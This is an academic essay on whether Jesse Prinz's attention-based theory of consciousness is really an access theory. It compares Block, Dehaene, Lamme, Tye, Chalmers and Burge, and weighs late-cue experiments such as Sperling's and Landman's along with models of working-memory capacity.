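Suppose you are reading at a desk with a red cup at the edge of your view. You are attending loosely to the whole desk. Your visual system represents the cup's colour, its curved surface and its position relative to you. This representation could enter working memory but does not, because you are busy with the page. According to Prinz, you still attend to the cup and experience it.

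Whether you have access to the cup depends on what access means. Block's 1995 definition requires the content to be poised for use, which does not clearly settle the case. If someone asked whether anything on the desk was red, you could answer at once, which suggests the content is poised. But the content would have to enter working memory before you could answer, so it may not be poised yet. On Stoljar's version, you have access if your loose attention is enough to make you poised to answer or to reach for the cup.

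Block's later definition gives a clear answer. Your brain has not broadcast the cup's content, so you do not have access to it.

The cup *is* accessible in the broad sense that Block describes. It would also be accessible in that sense if you were so absorbed in the page that you were not attending to the cup at all, as long as its representation would enter the workspace if your attention shifted. Workspace theorists call such a state preconscious. Prinz would say that you do not experience the cup in that situation.

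Prinz's condition therefore lies between Block's two senses of accessibility. It is weaker than being in the workspace and stronger than being able to enter it if attention shifts. Block allowed that someone could frame such a notion, but warned that the challenge would be to avoid postulating it ad hoc. Prinz can reply that he derives his notion from what attention tasks have in common, but this reply depends on his claim that those tasks share a single mechanism.

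Broadcast, like attention on Prinz's definition, is a kind of availability, since the consuming systems can use what is in the workspace but need not. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) described what we experience as consciousness as "the global availability of information". So we can't distinguish the two theories by saying that Prinz requires only a possibility, while the workspace theory requires something that actually happens.

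Suppose you now glance at the cup and encode it. You can mention it, plan to wash it or try to remember where you bought it, but you may do none of these. The cup's representation was available *to the store* before the glance, and now its content is available *to the systems that use the store*.

Contents in the workspace are roughly like books on a library's open shelf, which has room for only four books and is open to any reader. Contents that a person attends to without encoding are like a book that a librarian has put in the lift from the basement. It can go on the shelf, but no reader can take it yet.

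Prinz therefore cannot answer the charge just by pointing out that he requires only availability, because contents in the workspace are also available and need not be in use. His critics, though, cannot assume that the two kinds of availability are the same just because they share a name. A person who could gain an ability does not always count as already having it. Someone who could learn Finnish cannot yet speak it, but someone who could answer a question after looking at her notes for a second may already seem to have access to the answer. To defend premise 5, the critics need to argue that encoding is more like glancing at the notes than like learning Finnish.

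This is harder to show if working memory is only a gateway. The cup's content would then have to enter working memory and be broadcast from there before you could use it to answer a question.

### Prinz among the other theories

Michael Tye, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, uses the word "poised" in his theory of experience. Stoljar notes that Block had used the word only to define access. According to Gottlieb, Tye holds that an experience has abstract, nonconceptual content and is poised, meaning that it is "ready and available to make a direct impact" on beliefs and desires. Tye also thinks that to be visually conscious of a thing, a person must be able to attend to it and wonder "What's that?"

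Tye's theory is an access theory because it makes readiness to influence beliefs and desires part of experience. So a theory can be an access theory without requiring content to be in a global workspace. But it does not follow that Prinz's theory is one, because Tye requires content to be ready to affect beliefs and desires *directly*, whereas Prinz's attended contents may have to enter working memory first.

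Lamme's theory requires neither working memory nor readiness to affect beliefs. He defines consciousness as recurrent processing, in which higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones, and these send signals forward again. Block reports that Lamme does not claim to know this definition is correct, but thinks the study of consciousness cannot be scientific without it.

| Theorist | What makes a perceptual state an experience | What the content must be available to | The red cup, attended but not encoded |
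|---|---|---|---|
| Dehaene | It is in the global workspace | Reporting, reasoning, planning and memory | Not experienced |
| Carruthers | Its nonconceptual content is in the global workspace | Reporting, reasoning, planning and memory | Not experienced individually, though you may experience the gist of the desk |
| Tye | It has abstract, nonconceptual content that is poised | Beliefs and desires, directly | Experienced, if it is ready to affect them |
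| Prinz | It is an intermediate-level representation that the person attends to | Working memory | Experienced |
| Lamme | It involves recurrent processing | Nothing outside the sensory areas | Experienced, if the processing is recurrent |

If you get so absorbed in the book that you stop attending to the cup, Lamme can still say that you experience the cup, as long as the recurrent processing continues, but Prinz now has to agree with Dehaene that you do not.

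## Does the difference between accessible and accessed states answer the charge?

Prinz's main defence is that a perceptual state can be conscious even if working memory does not encode it. He sets this out in *Accessed, accessible, and inaccessible* (Prinz 2008), a commentary on Block's 2007 article. There he objects to Block's narrow use of "accessible" and proposes calling contents that are already in the workspace *accessed*.

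Prinz can distinguish three kinds of perceptual state. A state is inaccessible if the person does not attend to it, accessible if she does, and accessed if working memory has also encoded it. Prinz thinks experience begins with attention, before any encoding.

According to Prinz, attention enables some neurons in the perceptual areas to send signals to the frontal areas that serve working memory. Many groups of neurons may be able to do this at once. Competition between them and the demands of the task determine which groups get their information into working memory.

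Prinz can therefore agree with Block that people experience more than they have encoded. He disagrees when Block suggests that they may also experience things they cannot encode, like the face on G.K.'s left. Prinz cites work on divided attention and on people passively watching films as evidence that people can attend to things without encoding them. One of the studies he cites, by Goldberg and colleagues, concerns "prefrontal inactivation during sensorimotor processing". If the prefrontal cortex is less active while someone is absorbed in what she sees, she may be having experiences that she is not encoding, although low activity does not show that she is encoding nothing.

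### Where each theory draws the line

Prinz refers to Dehaene and Naccache's three sets of information: I1, which can never enter the workspace; I2, which would enter it if attended to; and I3, the part of I2 that is in it now.

Prinz's three kinds of state only roughly match these sets. His accessed states correspond to I3. But I2 includes things the person is not attending to, and Prinz calls those inaccessible. So his inaccessible states include all of I1 and some of I2, and his accessible states come from the rest of I2.

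Workspace theorists can agree that something remains. In their commentary on Block, Naccache and Dehaene say that people who glimpse an array of letters spread their attention over all of it, but that only rough content, such as the approximate number of letters, reaches the workspace. Prinz would say that these people attend to the individual letters without encoding most of them. He thinks they experience the letters' particular shapes, whereas Dehaene and Naccache think people experience only what is in I3.

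Lamme, by contrast, counts everything in I2 as conscious. He identifies I1 with a forward sweep of signals from the visual to the frontal areas in roughly the first 100 milliseconds. In I2, feedback (recurrent processing) begins within the visual areas, and in I3 it extends to the frontal areas. Lamme argues that I2 has more in common with I3 than with I1. The forward sweep mostly extracts features and sorts stimuli into categories. The feedback groups features into objects and separates them from the background, even when the person is not attending. Anaesthesia suppresses the feedback but not the forward sweep.

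Block accepts Lamme's conclusion but not his claim that neuroscience alone supports it. Any two things are alike in some respects, and I2 also resembles I1, because both lack the frontal activity found in I3. Block thinks the grouping of features matters because it accompanies perceptions we already know to be conscious.

Prinz needs a difference within I2 between states the person attends to and states she does not. His proposal with De Brigard that feedback into early visual areas is attention at work makes this harder. If Lamme is right that every state in I2 involves feedback, people would attend to everything in I2, and Prinz would have to count all of it as conscious. He would do better to say that only some feedback is attention.

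Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia (2020), in *Consciousness and information integration*, explain why the workspace theory requires encoding. Suppose a participant has to press a button only if she hears a sharp tone and sees a blob with soft edges. To decide whether to press it, she needs the instruction, the sound and the sight together in working memory. It would not help her if each were merely available for encoding.

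Brogaard and colleagues describe a version of the workspace theory in which information is conscious only if it is encoded in working memory and attention amplifies it. They trace one of Prinz's worries to the second requirement. If working memory can hold information that is unconscious because attention has not amplified it, then storage does not distinguish conscious contents from unconscious ones. Attention might do so by itself, as Prinz believes.

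In *The Conscious Brain*, Prinz adds that a good theory should locate consciousness outside the systems behind our highest cognitive abilities. His theory does this, because a representation that a person attends to can remain in the perceptual areas. But the location of an experience does not determine what makes it an experience, just as a border town lies entirely within one country but is a border town only because of its relation to another.

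### Block's reply: strong states without attention

Block replies that a state can be accessible without attention. He cites experiments in which Dehaene, Kouider and their colleagues used demanding tasks to draw as much attention as possible away from a stimulus. The stimulus still produced very strong brain activity, and Block says that Tse and colleagues found similar results in 2005. He concludes that these preconscious states are already potentially accessible, since a shift of attention would bring them into the workspace.

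Another commentary on Block's article, by Claire Sergent and Geraint Rees, describes how strong the brain response to a missed stimulus can be. People looking for two targets in a rapid series often miss the second one if it comes soon after the first. Sergent and Dehaene asked participants to rate the visibility of the second target, a word, from 0 to 100%. Participants rated missed words at zero, just as they did when there was no word. Yet the missed words produced strong, long-lasting brain responses.

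Prinz can reply that such states could *become* available but are not available yet. Iron is not soluble in water, even though dilute sulphuric acid turns it into iron sulphate, which is. Similarly, if attention has to change a representation before working memory can encode it, the original representation was not available.

This reply assumes that attention changes the representation. The psychologist Marisa Carrasco showed people two striped patterns and asked them which way the one with the higher contrast was tilted. Just before the patterns appeared, a dot flashed on one side of the screen. Participants were supposed to ignore it, but it drew their attention and made the pattern on that side look higher in contrast. According to Block, the effect is large enough to make an otherwise invisible stimulus visible.

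Block uses Carrasco's work against the broad sense of "accessible", but her finding also helps Prinz, because it suggests that a representation changes when attention shifts to it.

Preconscious states are a harder case than faint ones, because they are already strong. In his commentary, Prinz left open whether a state is made accessible by a distinctive pattern of firing or by activity above some critical level. If the level of activity alone were enough, a preconscious state might be accessible without attention.

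By 2010, De Brigard and Prinz favoured an account based on the pattern of firing. They suggest that attention makes certain inhibitory cells more active, and that these cells cause the neurons carrying sensory information to fire in step. Those neurons can then send signals forward for working memory to encode. Since neurons can fire strongly without firing in step, a preconscious state might be strong but still unavailable to working memory. Block's description of the experiments does not settle whether preconscious states lack this synchrony.

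Prinz cites a 2007 study of reading by Kouider and colleagues as support for the claim that people can attend to a stimulus without encoding it, while Block cites the same study to show that a stimulus can produce a strong, potentially accessible representation without attention. Both could agree that the participants had strong representations that they did not encode. Whether these representations belong in Prinz's category or Block's depends on whether the participants were attending to the stimuli, which we can't determine from the strength of the brain activity.

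Part of the disagreement is about the word "accessible". De Brigard and Prinz claim that perceptual information is accessible only if attention modulates it. This is false if "accessible" covers anything a person would encode after shifting her attention. If it covers only what she could encode without such a shift, preconscious states are not counterexamples. But Prinz then needs a way to identify accessible states without asking what the person experiences. Synchronous firing could provide one if researchers could show, independently of people's reports of experience, that it is what allows encoding.

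### Four senses of "available"

The senses of "available" in this dispute run from weak to strong. Each one requires more to have happened already.

| Sense of "available" | What must still happen for working memory to hold the content | What people would experience if this were the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Encodable after attention shifts | Attention has to shift, and working memory has to encode the content | Preconscious contents as well as attended ones |
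| Encodable as things stand | Working memory has to encode the content | Attended contents, whether or not they are encoded |
| Sent forward but not stored | Working memory has to store the signal | Only contents whose signals have left the perceptual areas |
| Stored | Nothing | Only contents in working memory |

Prinz cannot use the weakest sense, because it would make preconscious states conscious and he could no longer explain inattentional blindness by the absence of experience. He cannot use the strongest either, because the same perceptual states would then be conscious on his theory and on the workspace theory, at least if working memory is the workspace. He has to choose between the two middle senses, and his wording varies.

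In his 2008 commentary, Prinz says only that attention puts neurons in a position to send signals, which suggests that a content can be available before any signal is sent. In 2010, however, De Brigard and Prinz write of "broadcasting", which suggests that the signal has already been sent. Elsewhere in the same article, they say that a stimulus can be available to working memory even if it is never passed on.

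If Prinz means that the signal has already been sent, he has to answer an objection that Lamme raises against the workspace theory. When a second stimulus masks an image so that people do not see it, the image can still activate their prefrontal cortex. So sending a signal to the front of the brain is not enough to produce experience. Prinz could add that working memory must be able to encode the signal, but then encodability, more than the sending of the signal, would explain why a state is conscious.

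Prinz is better off with "encodable as things stand", but he needs to say which conditions must stay fixed. Suppose you attend loosely to eight objects and working memory can hold four. It could encode any one of the objects, but not all eight. Each can still be available, just as a hotel's last free room is available to you and to me, though we can't both take it. The philosophers Andy Clark and Julian Kiverstein argue similarly in their commentary on Block that each item can be available at a given moment, even if choosing a few rules out the rest.

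Suppose that working memory is full and cannot encode the red cup at the edge of your desk until it drops something else. Prinz would presumably not want your experience of the cup to stop for that reason. He can say that a content is available if working memory could encode it once it had room, provided that the perceptual representation stayed the same. The rule is principled because making room changes only working memory, whereas attention, on his account, changes the representation.

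Prinz has a harder time explaining the move from attending loosely to the whole desk to concentrating on the cup. If you have to concentrate on the cup before you can encode it, encoding it requires a shift of attention, just as encoding a preconscious content does. De Brigard and Prinz call this further step selection and say it happens within the field a person is already attending to. On this view, loose attention has already made the cup's representation encodable, and selection only determines whether working memory encodes it.

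Carrasco's result complicates this. If drawing attention to a pattern people already see can raise its apparent contrast, then concentrating on the cup probably changes its representation too. Prinz therefore needs the change from no attention to loose attention to differ in kind from the change from loose attention to concentration. He could say that the first makes the neurons fire in step and the second only strengthens their firing. But if synchrony increased gradually, with no point at which encoding became possible, there might be no sharp boundary between preconscious and accessible states. Experience might then have no sharp boundary either, or Prinz might have drawn the line in the wrong place.

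Even with a clear boundary, Prinz would have shown only that his theory differs from the workspace theory, not that it isn't an access theory. Clark and Kiverstein also require only potential availability, and they do so because they think experience is tied to access. They follow the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a state carrying information can underlie an experience only if it serves as input to a thinking, reasoning subject. On their view, a person experiences something only if information about it is at least momentarily ready for use in her reasoning, planning and deliberate action.

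Like Tye's theory, this view makes access part of experience without requiring encoding, although Prinz's condition may be one step further from reasoning than either. Kevin O'Regan and Erik Myin raise a related worry about Block's position. His evidence for experience beyond access comes from people who say they saw all the items in a display and can report details if a cue comes early enough. O'Regan and Myin suggest that what he calls phenomenal consciousness may therefore be a weaker form of access. Block can answer that reports are evidence of experience, not part of it, but Prinz cannot if he says availability is part of what makes a state conscious.

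### Burge's open door

In his commentary on Block, Tyler Burge doubts that accessibility can be part of an experience, because an experience is something that occurs and accessibility is a disposition. He asks why it should matter that an experience is accessible if it isn't accessed until after it has occurred.

Burge arrives at this question by considering when people begin to experience the items in a display. If they experienced an item only once it was in working memory, their impression of having seen it earlier would be an illusion. Burge thinks there is no good reason to think it is one, because the main job of working memory is to preserve perceptions that have already formed. He adds, more tentatively, that people can place an object in a broad category in less than 150 milliseconds, before a signal reaches working memory. Prinz can accept this, since he thinks that experience comes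 before encoding in working memory. But Burge sees no reason why an experience that comes before encoding should require the mere possibility of encoding.

Block welcomes the argument and restates it with an example. He asks why your sensation when you see something red now should consist partly in the fact that you would later say "I saw something red" if someone asked. He says philosophers who make potential access a condition of experience have been impressed by an analogy with dispositions such as solubility.

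The analogy is better than Block's example suggests. Salt in a dry jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. The availability of a perceptual state likewise does not depend on a later event, so Prinz does not have to say that something you do later helps to make your present state an experience.

Burge's own contrast, between occurrences and dispositions, counts against the view that an experience is only a disposition. But an event can belong to a certain kind partly because of a disposition. For example, eating a poisonous mushroom is an event, and the mushroom is poisonous because it tends to harm people who eat it. Similarly, Prinz could say that an experience is an episode of neural firing that working memory can encode.

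The difference between accessible and accessed states makes Prinz's view coherent, but it does not explain why accessibility should matter to consciousness. Prinz's best answer comes from his remark that the neural correlate of consciousness is the process underlying accessibility. The chemical structure that makes salt soluble is present even when the salt is dry. If an experience is like this structure, it is fully present before anything is encoded in working memory, and its availability for encoding contributes nothing to it. On this view, experience and availability occur together because the process that constitutes the experience also produces the availability.

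The difference between accessible and accessed states answers the charge only if an experience would continue after a surgeon cut every path to working memory. If experience also requires an open path, Prinz's theory is still open to the charge that it is an access theory, and he still has to explain to Burge why the path matters.

De Brigard and Prinz do not claim that their evidence settles how attention and consciousness are related. Attention might cause or enable consciousness as a separate process, or the two might have the same neural correlate. They find it simpler to suppose a single process. But even a single process could count as an experience either because of how the neurons fire or because of what their firing makes possible.

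To test this directly, researchers would have to keep the attentional process going while disabling working memory. The person would then probably lose her usual means of telling them whether she was still having the experience.

### Chalmers's alternative

In *Is there Consciousness Outside Attention?*, a set of comments on Prinz, Chalmers suggests another way to use the distinction: consciousness requires accessibility, while attention requires access. This would mean that people can experience things without attending to them. Prinz thinks that you experience something because you attend to it. Chalmers suggests the reverse, that being conscious of something allows you to attend to it.

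For Prinz, the woman who notices a pneumatic drill at noon experienced the noise during the morning only if she was already attending to it, perhaps loosely, as part of her surroundings. On Chalmers's proposal, she could have experienced it all morning because the information was accessible, and attended to it only at noon, when she accessed it. Her earlier experience would explain how she could turn her attention to the noise.

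Chalmers thinks his proposal fits our ordinary picture of attention as a searchlight moving within a field of consciousness. On this proposal, experience is also less fragmented than it would be if things dropped out of consciousness whenever people stopped attending to them. But he does not claim that the experiments favour his proposal, and he thinks the existing evidence is broadly compatible with both views.

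Chalmers's proposal may also give him a better answer to the charge of making access part of experience. If people can attend to things because they are conscious of them, an experience could be accessible because it is conscious. Prinz cannot say this while also using attention to explain why a state is conscious. But if Chalmers gave this answer, he could no longer use accessibility to explain what makes a state an experience.

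Chalmers also has to say which states are accessible. He observes that conscious contents are typically available for attention and that unconscious ones are not. But preconscious states are available for attention, since they would enter the workspace if attention shifted to them. If this availability is enough for experience, people may experience the words that they rate as completely invisible. To avoid this result, Chalmers, like Prinz, would need a stronger sense of "accessible", but his could not require that the person is already attending.

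## Do briefly shown displays reveal experience beyond access, or beyond availability?

Block's best-known evidence that people experience more than they access comes from displays that vanish before participants learn which part they must report. Prinz accepts this evidence, since he agrees that people experience more than working memory has encoded, but he denies that they experience anything it could not encode.

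### The experiments

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters and digits for 50 milliseconds. According to Block, they said they could see all or almost all of the characters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then added a tone just after the display vanished. A high tone meant participants should report the top row, an intermediate tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. They could now report all or almost all of the characters in the indicated row.

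Participants did not know which tone would sound, so they could not prepare for one row. Their score on the cued row therefore indicates how much of the whole display they had retained. If they could name three of the four characters in any row, they must have had information about roughly nine of the twelve. The results were the same whether the display lasted 15 milliseconds or 500, but the extra information faded within a few hundred milliseconds after the display disappeared.

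Rogier Landman and colleagues, working in Lamme's group, found information that lasted longer. In 2003 they showed people a ring of eight rectangles for half a second. After a blank interval, a second ring appeared with a line pointing to one rectangle, and participants had to say whether that rectangle had changed orientation. They could keep track of about four rectangles in this condition. When the line appeared with the first ring, they could keep track of almost all eight. When it appeared during the blank interval, they still managed six or seven, even 1.5 seconds after the first ring had gone.

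In another version, either the size or the orientation of a rectangle could change. Participants did no worse than when only size could change, which suggests that they had retained the two features together.

In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) showed people displays of up to 32 rectangles. A cue pointed to one rectangle 10 milliseconds after the display vanished, one second after, or when a new display was already on the screen. With white rectangles on a black background, people did almost perfectly when the cue came after 10 milliseconds. By Block's account, they retained about 16 of the 32 rectangles when it came after a second, and a little over four once the new display had appeared.

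Sligte and colleagues rotated all the uncued rectangles between the two displays to prevent participants from remembering a few large patterns instead of many separate rectangles. A control experiment showed that the rotation had exaggerated the benefit of the late cue by about 20%, but most of the benefit remained. The late cue also roughly doubled the number of items people retained from displays of eight letters and digits, which are harder to group. The 32-item displays contained rectangles, although Block describes them as alphanumeric.

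People may instead have been looking at an afterimage, like the spot that lingers after a camera flash. This explains some of the performance with the earliest cue, because a flash of light just after the display removed the advantage of high-contrast rectangles. When the cue came a second later, the flash made no difference, but a screen of irrelevant rectangles reduced performance to the level people reached with no late cue. Sligte and colleagues conclude that activity in the visual and temporal cortex, not the retina, preserves the information in a fragile short-term store that lasts at least four seconds.

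### What Block infers

Block takes participants at their word when they say they saw all or almost all of the items. Their ability to report any item the experimenter cues supports this claim. He concludes that they had specific experiences of between eight and 32 items. The global workspace holds about four. If experience has a larger capacity than the workspace, the two cannot be the same system, and experience must depend at least partly on something outside the workspace.

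Block adds an argument from neuroscience. If recurrent activity at the back of the head is enough for experience, even when the brain does not broadcast its content, that would explain how people can experience more than the workspace holds. A theory that requires broadcast does not explain this, so he prefers the theory that does not require it.

This comparison leaves out Prinz's theory, which also explains why experience has a larger capacity than the workspace. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer recurrent activity to availability.

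In the 1990s, Block argued that Sperling's experiment directly showed experiences that were not cognitively accessible. In 2007 he makes a weaker claim, that experience goes beyond what is already in the workspace. He grants that any one of the items is "accessible if properly cued", and that participants know they see all or almost all of them. He also admits that he had not tried to directly rule out *potential* access, which is the kind Prinz requires, as part of experience.

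Other writers sometimes give overflow a stronger meaning. *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 review, describes it as the claim that people can have experiences "they are not aware of having". Sperling's participants are poor evidence for that claim, because they said they had seen all the letters.

### Unencoded or unavailable?

In his commentary on Block, Prinz says that Sperling's experiment involves accessibility without complete encoding. A participant who might have to report any row has good reason to spread her attention over all three. If she does, every letter becomes available to working memory, and the tone helps determine which letters get encoded.

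Prinz contrasts Sperling's participants with people who miss a stimulus because they are attending to something else. Those people insist they saw nothing and do no better than chance at guessing whether anything was there, whereas Sperling's participants say they saw an array of letters. Prinz thinks attention explains the difference, and that Block treats the two situations as too similar.

A late-cue experiment cannot easily show that people experience letters that are not available to working memory. Suppose a participant hears the low tone and correctly reports the bottom row. Her success is some evidence that she experienced those letters, but it also shows that working memory could encode them. If she gets the row wrong, she may have experienced letters that never became available, but her visual system may also have represented them badly or lost them before the tone. A larger display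 or a later cue changes how many letters she can report but doesn't remove this problem.

The best candidate for experience beyond availability would be a case where people say they saw more than a cue can recover. For example, participants might insist that they saw all 32 rectangles sharply, although even an immediate cue recovers only 16. Someone might argue that they experienced the other 16 without being able to encode them, but the only evidence for this would be the participants' word. Block has reason to trust what people say about the whole display partly because the cue confirms it, and no cue could confirm what they say about these 16.

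The experiments do not confirm Prinz's account either. The tone may shift the participant's attention to letters she was not attending to before. If so, those letters were previously available only in the weak sense that preconscious states are, and Prinz would have to say that she had not experienced them. Her instructions make it likely that she attended to the whole display, but they do not show that her attention made every letter encodable before the tone.

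To separate experience from availability, researchers would have to vary attention while the display is visible and test whether experience of it disappears. Sperling's tones and Landman's lines affect only what happens after the display is gone.

### Seeing letters, or seeing that there are letters

On the usual interpretation of the results, participants' brains must have represented most of the individual letters in some form before the cue, because participants could report whichever row the experimenter chose. Block's critics doubt that these representations were conscious.

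David Papineau, in his commentary on Block, distinguishes experience of a scene from experience of the items in it. A participant might consciously see a three-by-four array of characters without consciously seeing that the first one is an F. Without a cue, she can report the array but not most of the letters. Papineau concludes that experience may match access. He grants that you cannot photograph an array without photographing its characters, but he thinks conscious seeing involves recognising things, and people can recognise an array without recognising each thing in it.

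Naccache and Dehaene give a similar account and use it to predict that if an experimenter replaced one letter with another, or even with a digit, before the participant focused on it, she might not notice. She would still say she could see all the letters.

The distinction also applies to the woman who notices a pneumatic drill at noon. In *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, Schlicht (2012) suggests that she may have been dimly conscious of a noise all morning, and that at noon attention gave her the more specific experience of a drill. Her earlier experience would then have been real but much less detailed.

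Dehaene and Naccache had earlier suggested that people mistake letters they could experience for letters they are experiencing. Block compares this to thinking a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door. Similarly, participants might think they are experiencing every letter because they experience any letter they attend to.

People do make mistakes of roughly this kind. In experiments by George McConkie and colleagues, a computer tracked readers' eyes and kept the text normal only from a few letters to the left of where they were looking to about 15 letters to the right. The readers thought the whole page was normal. Block replies that people build up their experience of a page over many glances. Sperling's displays were too brief for that, which limits what the reading experiments can show about them. But the refrigerator-light illusion requires only that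 people can shift attention among letters that their visual system still represents, not that they move their eyes.

Block gives three reasons for believing that participants experienced the individual items. They looked straight at Landman's rectangles for half a second, which is long enough to see an orientation clearly. People also say they see all the letters in an array when nobody has asked them to report any particular one, so their impression does not seem to come from noticing how easily they can retrieve the letters. And participants often say they read their answers off an impression they had before the cue.

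He also argues that if the cue turned a general experience into a specific one, people should notice the change, as they do when a distant shape comes into view. Nobody seems to have reported such a change, and Block says he has looked for it in his own experience without success. This is weak evidence, because if each letter became conscious exactly when a person turned her attention to it, she would have no earlier close look to compare it with. Similarly, people don't notice a refrigerator light coming on, because it is already lit whenever they look inside.

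Block's strongest evidence comes from a task without late cues. Vincent Di Lollo devised a grid of 25 squares with a dot in every square but one. The experimenter shows 12 of the dots, pauses briefly, and then shows the other 12, and the participant has to find the empty square. This is easy for someone who has the impression of a single full grid. Geoffrey Loftus and David Irwin asked participants in a separate test to rate how complete the grid looked, from 1 for two separate displays to 4 for one whole grid. The ratings corresponded almost perfectly to how well people could find the missing dot. People's reports of their experience therefore agreed with a measure of the detail they had retained.

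James Brockmole and colleagues later lengthened the pause to as much as five seconds and advised participants to imagine that the first dots were still there. People retained about four of the first 12 dots after a pause of a tenth of a second, but about ten after a pause of 1.5 seconds or more. Block thinks they had formed a mental image by then, and since mental images are conscious, he concludes that people can experience many more than four items at once.

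This is good evidence that experience can be detailed, but weaker evidence that it goes beyond encoding. Ten dots on a grid may form a few larger shapes, and working memory can hold several features of one shape. Participants who deliberately keep an image in mind for several seconds are probably using working memory.

Sid Kouider and colleagues propose an intermediate possibility, that participants are conscious of fragments of all the letters. Block regards this as a version of his own view, because people would still have some specific experience of more than four items. He thinks the fragments must be fairly detailed, because in one of Sligte's experiments participants saw 16 bars whose orientations differed in steps of 45 degrees, and when cued a second later they still retained almost eight.

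Block also does not assume that experience must specify everything in view, just as an Impressionist can paint a hand without settling how many fingers it has. In his 2023 book, *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, he argues that perception differs in kind from thought because it is picture-like and does not use concepts. He uses this difference to criticise theories that tie consciousness to the prefrontal cortex. If he is right, the supposed general experience could be perceptual if it contains a blurred picture of 12 shapes, but classifying those shapes as letters would belong to thought.

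### What Prinz would lose

If the critics are right that, before the cue, people experience only the general scene, Prinz cannot consistently say that they are attending to the individual letters at that point, because he claims that attention is sufficient for an intermediate-level representation to become conscious.

Prinz would do better to say that participants were attending only to the array as a whole. The individual letters would then have been unavailable in his sense until the tone shifted attention to them. This keeps his theory consistent, but it removes some of his best evidence that people can experience things without encoding them. Participants can report the general scene without a cue, so working memory may already have encoded it. The experiments would then fit the workspace theory as well as they fit his.

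Prinz would also have to say what the general experience is like. "About a dozen letters" is an abstract description, and he holds that people do not experience such abstract representations. But he could say that participants see blurred, letter-like shapes in particular places, which would be intermediate-level representations. His view would then be close to Kouider's.

### Working memory without slots

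Block's argument depends on the claim that working memory holds only about four items. Steven Gross objects in *Perceptual Consciousness and Cognitive Access from the Perspective of Capacity-Unlimited Working Memory* that the experiments cannot establish this limit because researchers assume it when they calculate their results.

Landman's figures come from a formula associated with Cowan. It treats working memory as a set of slots, each holding one item. Suppose that a display has *n* rectangles and working memory holds *K* of them. If the cued rectangle is in a slot, the participant always answers correctly. If it is not, she guesses, and she says "changed" with probability *g*. Let *h* be the proportion of changes she detects and *r* the proportion of unchanged rectangles that she correctly calls unchanged. Then:

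*h* = *K*/*n* + (1 − *K*/*n*)*g*

*r* = *K*/*n* + (1 − *K*/*n*)(1 − *g*)

Adding the two equations eliminates *g* and gives *K* = *n*(*h* + *r* − 1). If a participant sees eight rectangles and is right 75% of the time on each kind of trial, then by this formula, she has stored 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4 rectangles.

She might have stored four rectangles perfectly and guessed about the rest, or stored all eight imprecisely, each well enough to give the right answer three times out of four. The formula gives the same result either way.

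Gross points to experiments in which people have to reproduce a feature on a continuous scale. Their answers become less precise as the number of items increases, and they remember conspicuous items more precisely than the others. These results are hard to explain with slot models. Some newer models divide a limited resource among all the items, while others drop the limit and explain mistakes by interference between memories. Gross does not consider the matter settled, since some researchers still defend slots.

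If working memory has no slots, late cues may help for other reasons. A cue might protect one memory from interference, show the participant which information she can ignore, or stop her from confusing the positions of two items. The figures of roughly eight, six and four in Landman's experiment would then not show that people lost items as information passed from one store to another. Sperling's tone came so soon after the display that it may even have affected which letters the visual system represented. In that case, participants need not have represented all 12 letters before the tone, consciously or unconsciously.

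Gross concludes that how detailed experience is and whether it requires access are separate questions. Working memory might hold all 12 letters imprecisely, so that people had a detailed experience and had access to all of it. But even a large working memory may not always encode as much as it could, so Block could still look for a case in which someone experiences an item that her working memory has not encoded.

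Prinz's definition of attention does not mention a limit on working memory, so the newer models do not refute it. But he still needs cases in which people attend to something without encoding it. The late-cue experiments seemed to provide such cases, but they do not if working memory imprecisely encodes each letter as soon as attention makes it available. Prinz and the workspace theorists could then agree about what Sperling's participants experienced.

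Even if working memory does have a small capacity, participants' success with late cues may also fail to show that they experienced something they had not encoded. Zerr, Gayet and colleagues (2021), in *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice*, contrast the idea that late cues transfer information from a larger store with the idea that they redistribute resources *within* working memory. If they redistribute resources, working memory may already have held some information about the cued item.

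### Can a late cue create an experience?

Block assumes that the tone reveals what people had already experienced. Joshua Myers argues that participants may not have been conscious of the letters until the tone drew their attention to them. Unconscious representations could explain participants' accuracy just as well as conscious ones, so accuracy alone does not show which kind they had.

Myers uses this to defend the view, shared by Prinz, that consciousness requires attention. But Myers treats attention as a form of access and assumes that people were not attending to the individual letters before the cue. If Prinz is right that they were attending diffusely to all of them, the letters could have been conscious before the cue even if consciousness requires attention.

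Experiments by Claire Sergent and her colleagues suggest that a cue can make someone conscious of a stimulus after it has gone. They showed people a barely visible striped patch and then drew attention to the place where it had been. The cue improved accuracy and ratings of visibility, even when it came 400 milliseconds after the patch disappeared.

Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace*, went further by disrupting the visual information before giving the cue. They showed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that made it hard to see. About a fifth of a second after the word disappeared, participants heard a related or unrelated word, such as "porcupine" or "automaton" after "hedgehog". They then tried to name the written word and to say whether it had been in capitals or,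 in some experiments, where on the screen it had appeared.

A related spoken word made participants better at identifying the written one. They also became better at detecting whether there had been a written word at all, which is harder to explain as guessing "hedgehog" from "porcupine". They did not become better at reporting the written word's case or position. Rimsky Robert and colleagues conclude that the cue can make people aware of a word's meaning after they have lost the visual details.

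This would be a problem for Prinz's theory if participants experienced an abstract meaning with no sensory content. He could reply that they experienced the word in inner speech, which he thinks is one way people become conscious of their thoughts. The result is also only indirect evidence about Landman's displays, because Rimsky Robert and colleagues deliberately made their words hard to see, whereas Landman's participants had a clear view of the rectangles for half a second. A cue may create an experience of the word but only help people report their experience of the rectangles.

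*Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, published in October 2026, describes a simpler cue, an alerting tone played after the stimulus. When the stimulus was easier to see, the tone could change how often people said they had seen it. Because the experimenters measured only what people said afterwards, they could not tell whether the stimulus had been preconscious before the tone, as the workspace theory implies, or already conscious but not accessed, as Block's theory allows.

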